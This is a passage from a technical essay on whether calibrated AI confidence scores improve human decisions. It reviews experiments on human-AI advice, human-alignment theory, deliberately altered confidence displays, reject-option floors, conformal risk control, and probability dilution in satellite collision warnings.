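Students with a confidence of 1 adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 for each of the four steps up to a confidence of 5 gives about 0.5 to 1, or 34%, close to the 36% observed among students at that level. Cohen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and point out that resisting advice is good only when the advice is wrong. The result therefore does not show that confident students relied on the AI more appropriately.

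Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used training to try to make people's self-confidence more accurate. They used the census income task again and chose 20 cases on which the model was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right. In their first study, 50 people saw the model's confidence and 44 did not, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who saw it followed less of the model's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so it seems to have made them more cautious about the advice in general.

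People whose own confidence was badly calibrated made more errors both when the model was right and when it was wrong (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34). These correlations do not establish that misplaced confidence led them to misuse the advice, because someone who is bad at guessing incomes will tend to have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy and make more errors, even if the gap does not cause the errors.

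The second study compared three kinds of training in 241 people, without any AI. Some participants had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong. Others did 20 extra cases with the right answers supplied, and saw a reliability diagram of their own confidence. Both methods reduced calibration error, but the third, betting on one's answers, did not detectably reduce it. Untrained participants were less well calibrated than the first two groups, but thought their own confidence was more appropriate.

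In the third study, 57 people received the training with extra cases and a diagram and 60 did not. Both groups then worked with the AI and saw its confidence. The trained group's final answers were more accurate, and they rejected the AI's correct advice less often. However, they accepted wrong advice about as often as the untrained group, and when they initially disagreed with the AI, they were no more likely to end up with the right answer. Before seeing any advice, the trained group was right 78% of the time, already above the AI's 75%, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The training included 20 cases with answers, which may have taught them to predict incomes better. That would explain much of the gain without any change in how they used the AI.

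The training also made people more likely to side with whichever party was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, but increased them when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Ma and colleagues note that such mismatches occur even with a well-calibrated AI, but should be in the minority.

### Probabilities, reasons and instructions to take care

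Cohen and colleagues also compared probabilities with other kinds of help. In one experiment, 100 students each did ten hard visual puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. With the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of every option, they were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Accuracy was highest with probabilities, but the differences between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

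The students apparently could have made better use of the probabilities. The researchers later applied a simple rule to the responses, taking the AI's answer if its top probability was well ahead of the next one and otherwise keeping the student's. This gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the same students on their own answers. The researchers devised the rule as a benchmark and did not test it on a separate group, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

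In the other experiment, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw the AI's probabilities were right 47% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI. Written explanations from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were of little use for spotting its errors, but students could check the argument in an explanation. Explanations did not have this advantage on the visual puzzles, perhaps because it is harder to check a verbal argument against a picture.

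Simply asking professionals to think about a tool's reliability may not help either. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, with three minutes for each. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses but no confidence score, and the list included the right diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points better to 13 points worse, which excludes the 15-point improvement the study was designed to detect.

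The physicians thought the list included the correct diagnosis in 151 of 200 judgments, but it did in only 100. They had no information to help them identify the lists that lacked it. The study therefore tests an instruction to be careful rather than calibrated confidence, which might have supplied that information.

### Where gains are likely

In these experiments, a confidence score can help only if it changes what a person should do. Some of the tool's scores must be below the accuracy she could reach another way, and others above it, and she must know roughly what that accuracy is. Recalibrating the scores helps further only if the old ones put some cases on the wrong side of that threshold. In the income task, the scores could not change what workers should do, because the workers had no better alternative even when the model was unsure. In the icing task, they probably could, because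 a pilot who doubted the advice could try something else and see how the aircraft responded.

The experiments on city photographs and logic puzzles may overstate the benefit of calibrated confidence because both used scripted AIs. Researchers chose which cases the AI got wrong, and these need not be the cases that people find hard. The income model was trained on real data, and it did make its errors mostly on cases that people find hard. An image classifier may be similar, since cloud or darkness that hides a launcher from the software often hides it from the analyst too. The analyst would then need a second sensor or a later image more than a better confidence score.

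Few of the participants resembled the analysts Davis has in mind. Only the pilots were professionals using a confidence display in a task like their own work, and they were in a simulator. Most of the others were students, volunteers or online workers, who lost at most a few cents or a small bonus for a mistake.

Experiments of this length also cannot test how well people find rare targets. If one image in a hundred shows a launcher, about two thirds of participants who look at 40 images will never see one. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, would be nearly useless, because a person who answered "no launcher" every time would be right on 99% of images. Researchers would have to count missed launchers and false alarms separately, and decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

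## Whether the confidence shown should be adjusted to the person

In the income task, calibrated scores could not improve decisions because the workers had almost nothing to add to the model's answers. A more basic objection to premise 3 applies even when an analyst knows things her tool does not. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that she can have a perfectly calibrated score, use it sensibly, and still miss the best decisions the score and her own judgment allow.

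The proof covers yes-or-no decisions. The analyst forms her own confidence that the answer is "yes" (say, that an image shows a launcher), sees the tool's confidence in the same answer, and decides. Here, she acts sensibly if a rise in either confidence never turns her "yes" into a "no". For example, if she reports a launcher when she and the tool are both 70% confident, she would also report one if both were 80% confident.

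### A calibrated score that sensible people cannot fully use

Suppose a detector gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.5, and the analyst's own confidence is either low or high. The four combinations are equally common.

| Detector's confidence | Analyst's own confidence | Images that show a launcher | Best answer | Best sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Low | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | High | 40% | No | Yes |
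| 0.5 | Low | 10% | No | No |
| 0.5 | High | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The detector is calibrated, since 60% of the images it scores at 0.6 show a launcher, as do 50% of those it scores at 0.5. The analyst's confidence is also informative, because launchers appear in 65% of the images where that confidence is high and 45% of those where it is low.

The best answers are right on 80%, 60%, 90% and 90% of the four kinds of image, which averages 80%. But they require her to answer "no" when both confidences are at their highest and "yes" when either one drops, which a sensible analyst won't do. If she says "yes" to the first or the last row, she must also say "yes" to the second, and her best remaining policy is right 75% of the time. The pattern is odd, but it could arise if decoys looked convincing to both the detector and the analyst.

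The general proof needs only one such reversal. At some score, the true rate of "yes" must be above the threshold where acting becomes the better choice when the person's confidence is lower, and below that threshold when her confidence is higher. (The threshold is 50% if both kinds of error are equally bad.) Any sensible policy then gets at least one of the two cases wrong, and changing that answer improves the result. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez construct infinitely many examples, including some in which the tool reports the exact probability given everything it can observe. The problem can remain even then because the person may have other information that divides cases with the same score into groups the tool cannot distinguish.

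Calibrated scores can still be useful despite the theorem. In the example, the analyst would be right 60% of the time alone and 55% by following the detector, so using both sensibly still gains her 15 points. The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call sensible behaviour "rational", but an analyst who had seen the table would be rational to answer "no" in the second row. Their point is that people are unlikely to discover such a rule.

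### Human-alignment

Their remedy is a property called human-alignment. A score is perfectly aligned with a person if the true rate of "yes" never falls when her confidence, the tool's confidence or both go up. No policy can then do better than the best sensible one. Small violations do little harm. Suppose the rate never falls by more than α once we set aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of her confidence. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best sensible policy's share of right decisions is at most 2.5α below the best possible share, or 5 percentage points for α = 0.02.

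Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If the detector displayed 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.6 and 0.5, its alignment would not change, but it would no longer be calibrated. In the example, the detector is perfectly calibrated but badly aligned, because when the analyst's confidence is high, the rate of launchers falls from 90% to 40% as the detector's score rises.

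Engineers can repair alignment by first asking the analyst for her confidence and then correcting the score separately for each level of it. This is multicalibration with groups defined by her confidence. In the example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.8 if her confidence is low and 0.4 if it is high, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.1 or 0.9. She can now answer "yes" to everything above 0.5 and be right 80% of the time. The new scores are still calibrated, now also within each level of her confidence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to go beyond average calibration, but no reason to display false numbers.

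However, the adjusted score already includes the analyst's first opinion, so if she then moves it towards that opinion, she counts the opinion twice. Two analysts may also see different scores for the same image, so an analyst who passes hers to a colleague must explain whose confidence went into it.

To see whether people behave sensibly, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people who had received AI advice on paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and incomes. People raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought before. The AI's confidence scores were best aligned for the city photographs, the only task in which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. On incomes, where alignment was worst, people with advice did almost exactly as well as the AI (discrimination of 0.799 against 0.800). The city result suggests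 that alignment helps, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers ask for caution because they did not vary alignment within a task.

### An experiment that varied alignment

They did so in a later experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. Each round had a pile of 65 red and black cards, of which the participant saw 21. She guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated her confidence that it was red. Then she saw the AI's confidence and could change her guess. She gained a point, worth £0.12, for each correct final guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

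Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, which was calibrated by construction. For each of its scores there were two piles, one redder than the score implied and one less red by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards people saw. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's score. The third saw a sample that reversed this difference, so that at any given score the pile that looked redder tended to be the less red one. The largest alignment error, meaning the largest fall in the rate of red where it should have risen, was 0.06 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.20 in the third.

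Participants who first guessed the minority colour in the pile switched to the majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group. Participants who first guessed the majority colour stuck with it one or two percentage points less often in the better-aligned groups.

Neither poor calibration nor the theorem explains the 15 points. In the preprint of the study, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report a measured ECE of 0.036 in the badly aligned group, lower than the 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two. They also compare the best sensible guesses with the best guesses of any kind, and the difference was barely noticeable in every group. Participants in the badly aligned group could have guessed sensibly and still done almost as well as the others.

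A simpler explanation is that the groups saw different cards. In the badly aligned group, the cards were biased towards the AI's score, so when the cards misled a participant, the AI's score often pointed the same way or only mildly the other way. In the group with exaggerated differences, the AI was more likely to firmly contradict a participant's mistake. The income task had the same problem, since people and the model found the same cases hard.

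A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its members saw cards biased in the same way as the badly aligned group's, but with AI scores that the researchers had corrected using games played by 302 other people. The correction reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. It raised the rate of majority-colour guesses by two points, both for people who had started with the right colour and for those who had started with the wrong one, though the evidence for the second increase was weak. That is a small gain for data from about 300 people, although Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a better correction to help more.

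### Whether people could learn the odd cases

An analyst who received feedback might eventually learn to answer "no" in the second row of the table. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how much experience this takes. It measures regret, the total value a learner loses over a series of cases compared with someone who uses the best policy from the start.

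Without alignment, a person's worst-case regret over T cases grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T), where H is the number of levels of her own confidence and B is the number of different scores the tool can give. With 4 levels and 100 scores, she may have to learn the right answer for each of 400 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the best policy is a single cutoff on the tool's score for each level of her confidence, so she has only 4 cutoffs to learn. Her regret then need not grow faster than √(H × T × log T), however many scores there are.

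The researchers also replayed the decisions from the card game and the four advice tasks to several learning programs. Except on the income task, the programs that assumed higher scores meant more "yes" cases lost less than one that learned each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The test involved no human learners, and the programs received the right answer after every case, whatever they had decided. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and an analyst who dismisses an image may never learn that it showed a launcher. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such situations to future work, along with tools whose alignment changes over time. They also warn that people may report their own confidence inaccurately, which would affect any attempt to measure or repair alignment.

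### Displaying more confidence than the tool has

A different proposal is to make the confidence score deliberately inaccurate because people do not give it the weight it deserves. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the same four kinds of task. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average judgment of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074).

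People gave this advice too little weight. In the first stage of the study, they changed their response only about half the time. On the paintings, they were right 63.7% of the time alone and 75.5% with advice, although the advice was right about 90% of the time. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* offers a possible reason, which is that people discount advice from both humans and AI when they can't see the adviser's reasoning. Committing to an answer first may also contribute. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already judged a pair of faces were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them. Even when they gave up a wrong answer, they were no more confident than people who were making a mistake.

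Vodrahalli and colleagues used the first-stage data to train a model of how people respond. One part predicted whether a person would react to the advice at all, and another predicted how far she would move. They then searched for the display that would make the model's final answers most accurate, using this rule for the confidence in the recommended answer:

log-odds displayed = α × original log-odds + β

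The constant β sets the minimum confidence shown. With β = 1, even advice barely better than a coin flip appears with 73% confidence. The best display had a high minimum and showed considerably more confidence than the advice deserved.

The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated version on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated the test in Britain with 50 people per task, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings, 1.7 on city photographs, and 5.2 overall. The combined American and British results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

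Human-alignment cannot explain these gains, because the rule keeps the scores in the same order and so leaves alignment unchanged. The advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people alone, exaggerated scores helped less than calibrated ones.

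The size of the benefit may also depend partly on what participants had heard about the advice's accuracy. In the first stage, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for the paintings. If later participants heard the same figure, the exaggerated confidence partly made up for it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts, and they assumed that people would not adapt to the altered scores.

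### Displaying less confidence in order to teach

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, reports that the best display showed less confidence than the AI's accuracy warranted. But the study concerns what people learn from an AI's scores and retain once the AI is gone. It does not measure the quality of decisions made with the AI present.

The participants were 300 online novices who judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that is evidence of cancer when abnormally concentrated. Half the cells were blasts. After seeing 40 examples, each person went through three phases:

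1. 100 judgments, each followed by the correct answer.
2. 100 judgments, each followed by the AI's prediction but not the correct answer.
3. 180 judgments with neither, of which the analysis used the 120 that were first judgments of a new cell.

In the last phase, a better Brier score gave participants a better chance of a $4 bonus.

The researchers gave everyone the same image classifier and told them it was about 94% accurate. They varied only how its predictions were displayed, with 100 people per version. The first version showed the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from people's averaged probability judgments. The second showed recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four fifths of the cells. The third showed only the label, "blast" or "non-blast".

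| Version displayed | AI's calibration error | People's error before seeing the AI | People's error afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | .036 | .063 | .041 |
| Recalibrated | .005 | .062 | Essentially unchanged |
| Label only | – | .067 | Essentially unchanged |

The error here is the reliability part of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency. Its square root, a typical gap, fell from about 25 to about 20 percentage points in the first group. This is a real improvement, but people were still badly calibrated. The advantage over the recalibrated version was .026 (95% interval .013 to .039), and over the label-only version .021 (.008 to .034).

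At the start, almost half of all judgments were at most 10% or at least 90%, which was far too extreme for people who were right about 70% of the time. Before the first group saw the AI, cells they gave a 90% chance of being a blast were blasts about two times in three, according to the preprint's fitted curve. In the final phase, this rose to about three times in four. The other two groups kept giving extreme answers.

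People did not learn which cells deserved caution. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in every group, with no evidence that the cautious display helped more, and discrimination did not improve reliably more with it either. An exploratory analysis also found no sign that people who had seen probabilities were better at matching their confidence to particular cells. They seem to have picked up a general level of confidence from the AI. The level shown by the recalibrated version suited a classifier with 94% accuracy but was too high for novices with 70% accuracy.

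By the same reasoning, an expert might learn to be underconfident from a cautious display. The experiment included no experts and used only one task and one classifier. It also tested people in the same session, so it is unknown whether what they learned lasts.

### What an altered score costs

Vodrahalli and colleagues got better decisions by exaggerating confidence, while the preprint's novices learned more from understated confidence. The same altered number therefore cannot both improve decisions and help novices learn, and neither change suits someone who needs to know how often the tool is right.

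Suppose a detector's calibrated confidence that an object is a launcher is 70%, but the display shows 90% so that analysts will take it seriously. An analyst who reads it literally will tell her commander to expect one error in ten, when the correct figure is three in ten. The mistake gets worse if she combines the score with other evidence. If a second, independent sensor gives a reading four times as likely for a launcher as for anything else, the odds should rise from 7:3 to 28:3, or 90%. Starting from the displayed 90%, or 9:1, she gets 36:1, or 97%.

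Altered scores also make the tool harder to audit. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, an auditor cannot tell from the display whether the detector has gone wrong or is working as intended. The organisation could keep the original scores in a separate log, but analysts and auditors would then be discussing different numbers for the same image.

The benefit of exaggerating confidence depends on how well the exaggeration matches the amount by which a person underweights advice, which varies between individuals. A new analyst who takes scores at face value will follow exaggerated ones too often. Experienced analysts may stop responding to the exaggeration, since people in the dot-counting experiment learned from feedback how to interpret an overconfident AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers in their tests, so their participants had little chance to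 adjust.

These objections are much weaker against scores that engineers have recalibrated for each level of a person's own confidence. Such scores match how often the predictions are right at each level, at least for the people whose records were used to fit them. Engineers still have to refit the scores when the users change.

A display could avoid most of these problems by keeping the calibrated score and changing what surrounds it. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their altered scores as a nudge for people who do not fully absorb what a confidence of 0.7 implies. A display could give that nudge openly by leaving the 70% alone and adding a line such as "on images like this one, the detector has been right more often than analysts working alone". Unlike a general exaggeration, the line would appear only where the records supported it. It is uncertain whether this would work as well as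 exaggerating the score. The worded scores in the income task changed how often workers followed the model but not how accurate the workers were. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared exaggerated scores only with unexaggerated ones, not with a plain recommendation beside a calibrated score.

For training, an instructor could likewise present the cautious probabilities as a careful beginner's, next to the classifier's calibrated ones. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* similarly recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version. The experiment did not test whether the cautious probabilities would still teach caution if learners knew that these probabilities understated the AI's accuracy.

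## How a confidence floor is set and what it guarantees

Under Premise 4, a floor on calibrated confidence keeps the error rate among actions within a known limit. A rule may state only a percentage, such as 95%, but in decision theory that percentage follows from how harmful mistakes would be.

Suppose a right action gains B, a wrong one costs C, and doing nothing has no effect either way. If a label is right with probability p, acting on it gains pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is more than zero when

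p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong action does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, then C = 19 and B = 1, and the floor is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%.

Often the alternative to acting is referral, which means passing the case to a person or to a further test. Suppose a referral costs r, a wrong action costs C and a right action costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p)C on average, which is less than r when

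p > 1 − r ÷ C

With r = 5 and C = 100, the floor is again 95%. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for yes-or-no questions, with the cost of a mistake fixed at 1. If a referral costs 0.2, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" when it is below 0.2, and refer everything in between. If a referral costs at least half as much as a mistake, the system should never refer, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

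### One floor for unlike decisions

Anyone who sets a floor is judging how bad a mistake is relative to the alternatives, whether or not they write that judgment down. A 90% floor implies that a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, or that a referral is a tenth as bad as a mistake. Every floor implies some ratio, so officials can't avoid weighing the harm of a wrongful arrest or a missed tumour, though they may dislike doing so.

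A single floor for different kinds of decision is therefore usually wrong. Suppose an analyst sees a possible launcher on her screen and can point a second sensor at it or report it. A wasted sensor pass loses 1 point and a useful one gains 4, so the floor for using the sensor should be 20%. A false report loses 19 points and a true one gains 1, so the floor for reporting should be 95%. If her organisation sets an 80% floor for both, she will not use the sensor at 50% confidence, although using it would gain 1.5 points on average. She will also report launchers at 85% confidence, losing 2 points on average each time.

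*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the referral cost in Chow's rule vary by case, so each case has its own floor. The cost can also change from hour to hour. If the people who handle referrals are so busy that the referral cost r rises from 5 to 20, the floor should drop from 95% to 80%.

### What calibration adds

The cost formulas use the true probability that a label is right. If a tool is calibrated, its users can put the displayed confidence into these formulas and get the right floor.

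The accepted-case error is the share of wrong answers among the cases that clear the floor. If the tool is calibrated, this error can be predicted by averaging one minus the confidence over those cases. Suppose the floor is 90%, and half the accepted cases have a confidence of 92% and half have 99%. The expected error is the average of 8% and 1%, or 4.5%. The floor guarantees only that the error is at most 10%, and its actual value depends on how far above the floor the cases lie.

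People can easily confuse the confidence floor with the average confidence of the accepted cases. A manager who wants no more than 5% errors might set a 95% floor, but with this tool a 90% floor would already meet her target, and a 95% floor would needlessly refer half of the accepted cases. However, if a wrong action loses 19 times what a right one gains, she should still refer the cases at 0.92, because each action on them would lose an average of 0.6 times the gain from a right action. A limit on the average error and a floor based on gains and losses can therefore lead to different decisions about the same case.

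Overconfidence makes the predicted error rate too low. If answers marked 0.92 are right 80% of the time and those marked 0.99 are right 90% of the time, the error rate among accepted cases is 15%, higher than even the 10% maximum that the floor seemed to guarantee.

This can happen even when a tool is not overconfident on average. Suppose every answer has an 85% chance of being right, but the tool randomly marks half of them 92% and half 78%. Its average confidence equals its accuracy. A 90% floor accepts only the answers marked 92%, and 15% of these are wrong instead of the 8% their confidence implies. When scores contain random error, a floor tends to select answers whose confidence is too high. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain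 large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

### Choosing a cutoff without calibrated numbers

An engineer can also set a floor without calibrated confidence, because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the floor a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the floor is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

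The engineer can even ignore what the scores mean, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. She runs the tool on labelled test cases, sorts its answers by score, and counts the errors from the top down. Here is an invented result for 1,000 test cases, in which each mistake costs 100 and each referral costs 5:

| Cases accepted, highest scores first | Wrong answers among them | Accepted-case error | Cost of mistakes and referrals |
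|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 5,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 3,400 |
| 700 | 13 | 1.9% | 2,800 |
| 900 | 53 | 5.9% | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% | 9,800 |

Accepting 700 cases costs the least, so she sets the cutoff at the score of the 700th case. Whether that score is 0.6 or 14,000 makes no difference to the result. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes this approach further, arguing that engineers never know the exact probabilities in practice and usually don't know the costs either. Its method sets cutoffs from a curve of correct detections against false alarms, subject to limits on how many cases the system may refer.

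A measured cutoff is enough if the tool does one fixed task, the stakes stay the same, and new cases come from the same source as the test cases. The engineer knows how often answers above the cutoff are right, so she has in effect calibrated the tool at that one point.

Calibration is worth more when users need probabilities at scores other than the cutoff. If the loss from a mistake drops from 100 to 25, the floor should drop from 95% to 80%. An analyst with calibrated scores can make that change herself, but if she has only a cutoff, she must ask the engineer for a new one. She also needs a probability, rather than a raw score such as 14,000, to combine the tool's output with a second sensor's reading using Bayes' rule, or to correct for launchers becoming rarer. If people see a score shown as 92%, many will read it as a 92% probability, whatever the engineer intended.

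### Coverage against error

Coverage is the share of cases that clear the floor. In the table, the error rises with coverage, because lowering the floor lets in cases that the tool gets wrong more often. Davis describes two ways to choose a floor that don't require stating any costs.

One way to set the floor is to fix the coverage and make the error as low as possible. An organisation with few analysts might require the tool to handle at least 80% of cases, so that referrals do not overload them. In the example, the tool would have to accept 100 of the 200 cases that rank just below the top 700. If errors are spread evenly among those 200, the error among accepted cases rises to about 4.1%. Davis warns that many of the accepted answers may still have low confidence.

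The other way is to set a limit on the error rate and maximize coverage within it, which suits work where people can tolerate only a certain rate of mistakes. With a 5% limit, the tool could accept about 846 cases. But one in five of the last 146 is wrong, so acting on one of them costs 20 on average, while referring it would cost 5. The limit allows this because it applies to the average error rate across all accepted cases, and the rate for the top 700 is well below 5%.

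A fixed error limit may also leave almost nothing to accept. Davis notes that some models can reach the required rate only by rejecting most of the data. Jothi measured the share of 10,238 answers that each system could handle automatically with at least 95% accuracy. The share was 76% for his smaller Beveridge model and zero for all five general language models. The general models failed because fewer than 95% of the answers tied at each model's maximum confidence were right, so even the strictest possible floor let too many errors through. At a 90% target, two of the five could handle more than 70% of answers, but the other three still could not handle any.

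Jothi attributes his model's result to calibration, but his measure depends only on how the scores order the answers and where they tie. Squaring every score would ruin the calibration but leave the 76% unchanged. His model was also more accurate overall, at 87% against 69% to 82% for the general models. More than half of the answers came from a benchmark he generated himself.

### How much a test can prove

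An error rate measured on test cases is only an estimate. Suppose 300 test cases clear the floor and the tool gets all of them right. If its true error rate on such cases were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1%. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

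If none of the accepted cases are errors, the limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of accepted cases. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 accepted cases without a mistake. If only one case in ten clears the floor, she must label about 30,000 cases to get them. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but 300 images from a single satellite pass, all taken in the same light, would not be.

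Choosing the floor adds another source of error. An engineer who tries many floors and keeps the one with the best result will tend to keep one that did well partly by chance. She can avoid this by choosing the floor on one set of cases and measuring its error on another. Or she can list the candidate floors in advance, test them from the strictest down, and stop at the first one that fails.

*Conformal risk control*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced in 2022, builds the allowance for limited data into the choice of floor. The engineer takes n labelled cases and decides on a limit α for the chance that a new case will be both accepted and wrong. She then uses the lowest floor for which

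(accepted wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the floor may let through at most 9 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the new case itself being an error. The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning it holds whatever pattern the data follow, and it doesn't require calibrated scores. If the scores separate right answers from wrong ones badly, the method still keeps to the limit by accepting very few cases.

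The limit is on accepted errors as a share of all cases, including those the tool refers. If only 20% of cases clear the floor, a 1% limit allows up to 5% of accepted cases to be wrong. The basic method can't limit this second rate directly because its proof requires a quantity that never rises when the floor does. Raising the floor never increases the number of accepted errors, but it can increase their share of accepted cases, because the highest-scoring cases are sometimes wrong more often.

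Other conformal methods do limit the share of bad outputs among those selected. In *Conformal Alignment* (2024), Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren select outputs of large models so that this share stays, on average, below a chosen level. Their method compares each new output's score with the scores of labelled outputs known to be bad. They tested it on question answering and radiology reports.

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A new sensor or an adversary who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption, just as it breaks calibration. The guarantees also hold only on average, so one calibration set may by chance produce a floor that is too low, and the error on night images can exceed the limit if the error on day images is well below it.

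So an organisation with enough labelled cases from the right source can keep errors among actions within a known limit without calibrated confidence. Fitting a temperature also requires labelled cases from that source.

### Satellite collision warnings

Operators who protect satellites have almost no labelled mistakes to learn from. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) counts only one collision that operators failed to prevent because they made a wrong decision, the one between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009. Operators therefore have to rely on a computed probability.

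When tracking data predict that two objects will pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction, analysts calculate the probability that they will collide. If the probability exceeds a threshold, commonly 1 in 10,000, the operator moves the satellite. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, report that NASA, the European Union's tracking service and the French and Japanese space agencies work in roughly this way. The threshold is low because moving the satellite is the cautious choice. By the reasoning in Chow's rule, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre.

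The usual calculation starts from the predicted miss distance D. It centres a bell-shaped distribution on the predicted position and finds how much of it lies within the combined radius R of the two objects. If the uncertainty S (a standard deviation) is the same in both directions and much larger than R, the result is close to

R² ÷ (2S²) × e^(−D² ÷ (2S²))

Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 200 metres:

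| Uncertainty | Computed probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Chance that a direct hit would produce a predicted miss of 200 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.000007 | No | 0.03% |
| 140 m | 0.0009 | Yes | 36% |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | No | 98% |

With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the data are good evidence that the objects will miss. At 1,000 metres they are hardly evidence at all, and the computed probability of collision is low only because the distribution is spread so widely that little of it falls on any one spot. Worse tracking has changed the decision from "move" to "don't move", an effect engineers call probability dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare it to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not next to each other, but only because there are so many places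 they could be.

### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; journal version 2019), Balch, Martin and Ferson asked how often operators using the threshold would detect a real collision. They imagined two objects on a collision course and worked out how random errors in the tracking data would affect the computed probability. At a threshold of 0.00044, which NASA had used to mark high-risk conjunctions, operators would detect 91% of head-on collisions if the uncertainty was 10 times the objects' combined radius. At 20 times they would detect 65%, and above about 34 times they would detect none, because no possible data could raise the probability above the threshold. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, operators would therefore get no warning unless the uncertainty was below about 170 metres. Balch and colleagues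 say that uncertainties of more than 10 times the combined radius are normal.

An approximation that Morris, Hejduk and Newman give in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* reproduces these figures. With equal uncertainty in both directions it becomes

share of direct hits detected ≈ 1 − 2 × threshold × (S ÷ R)²

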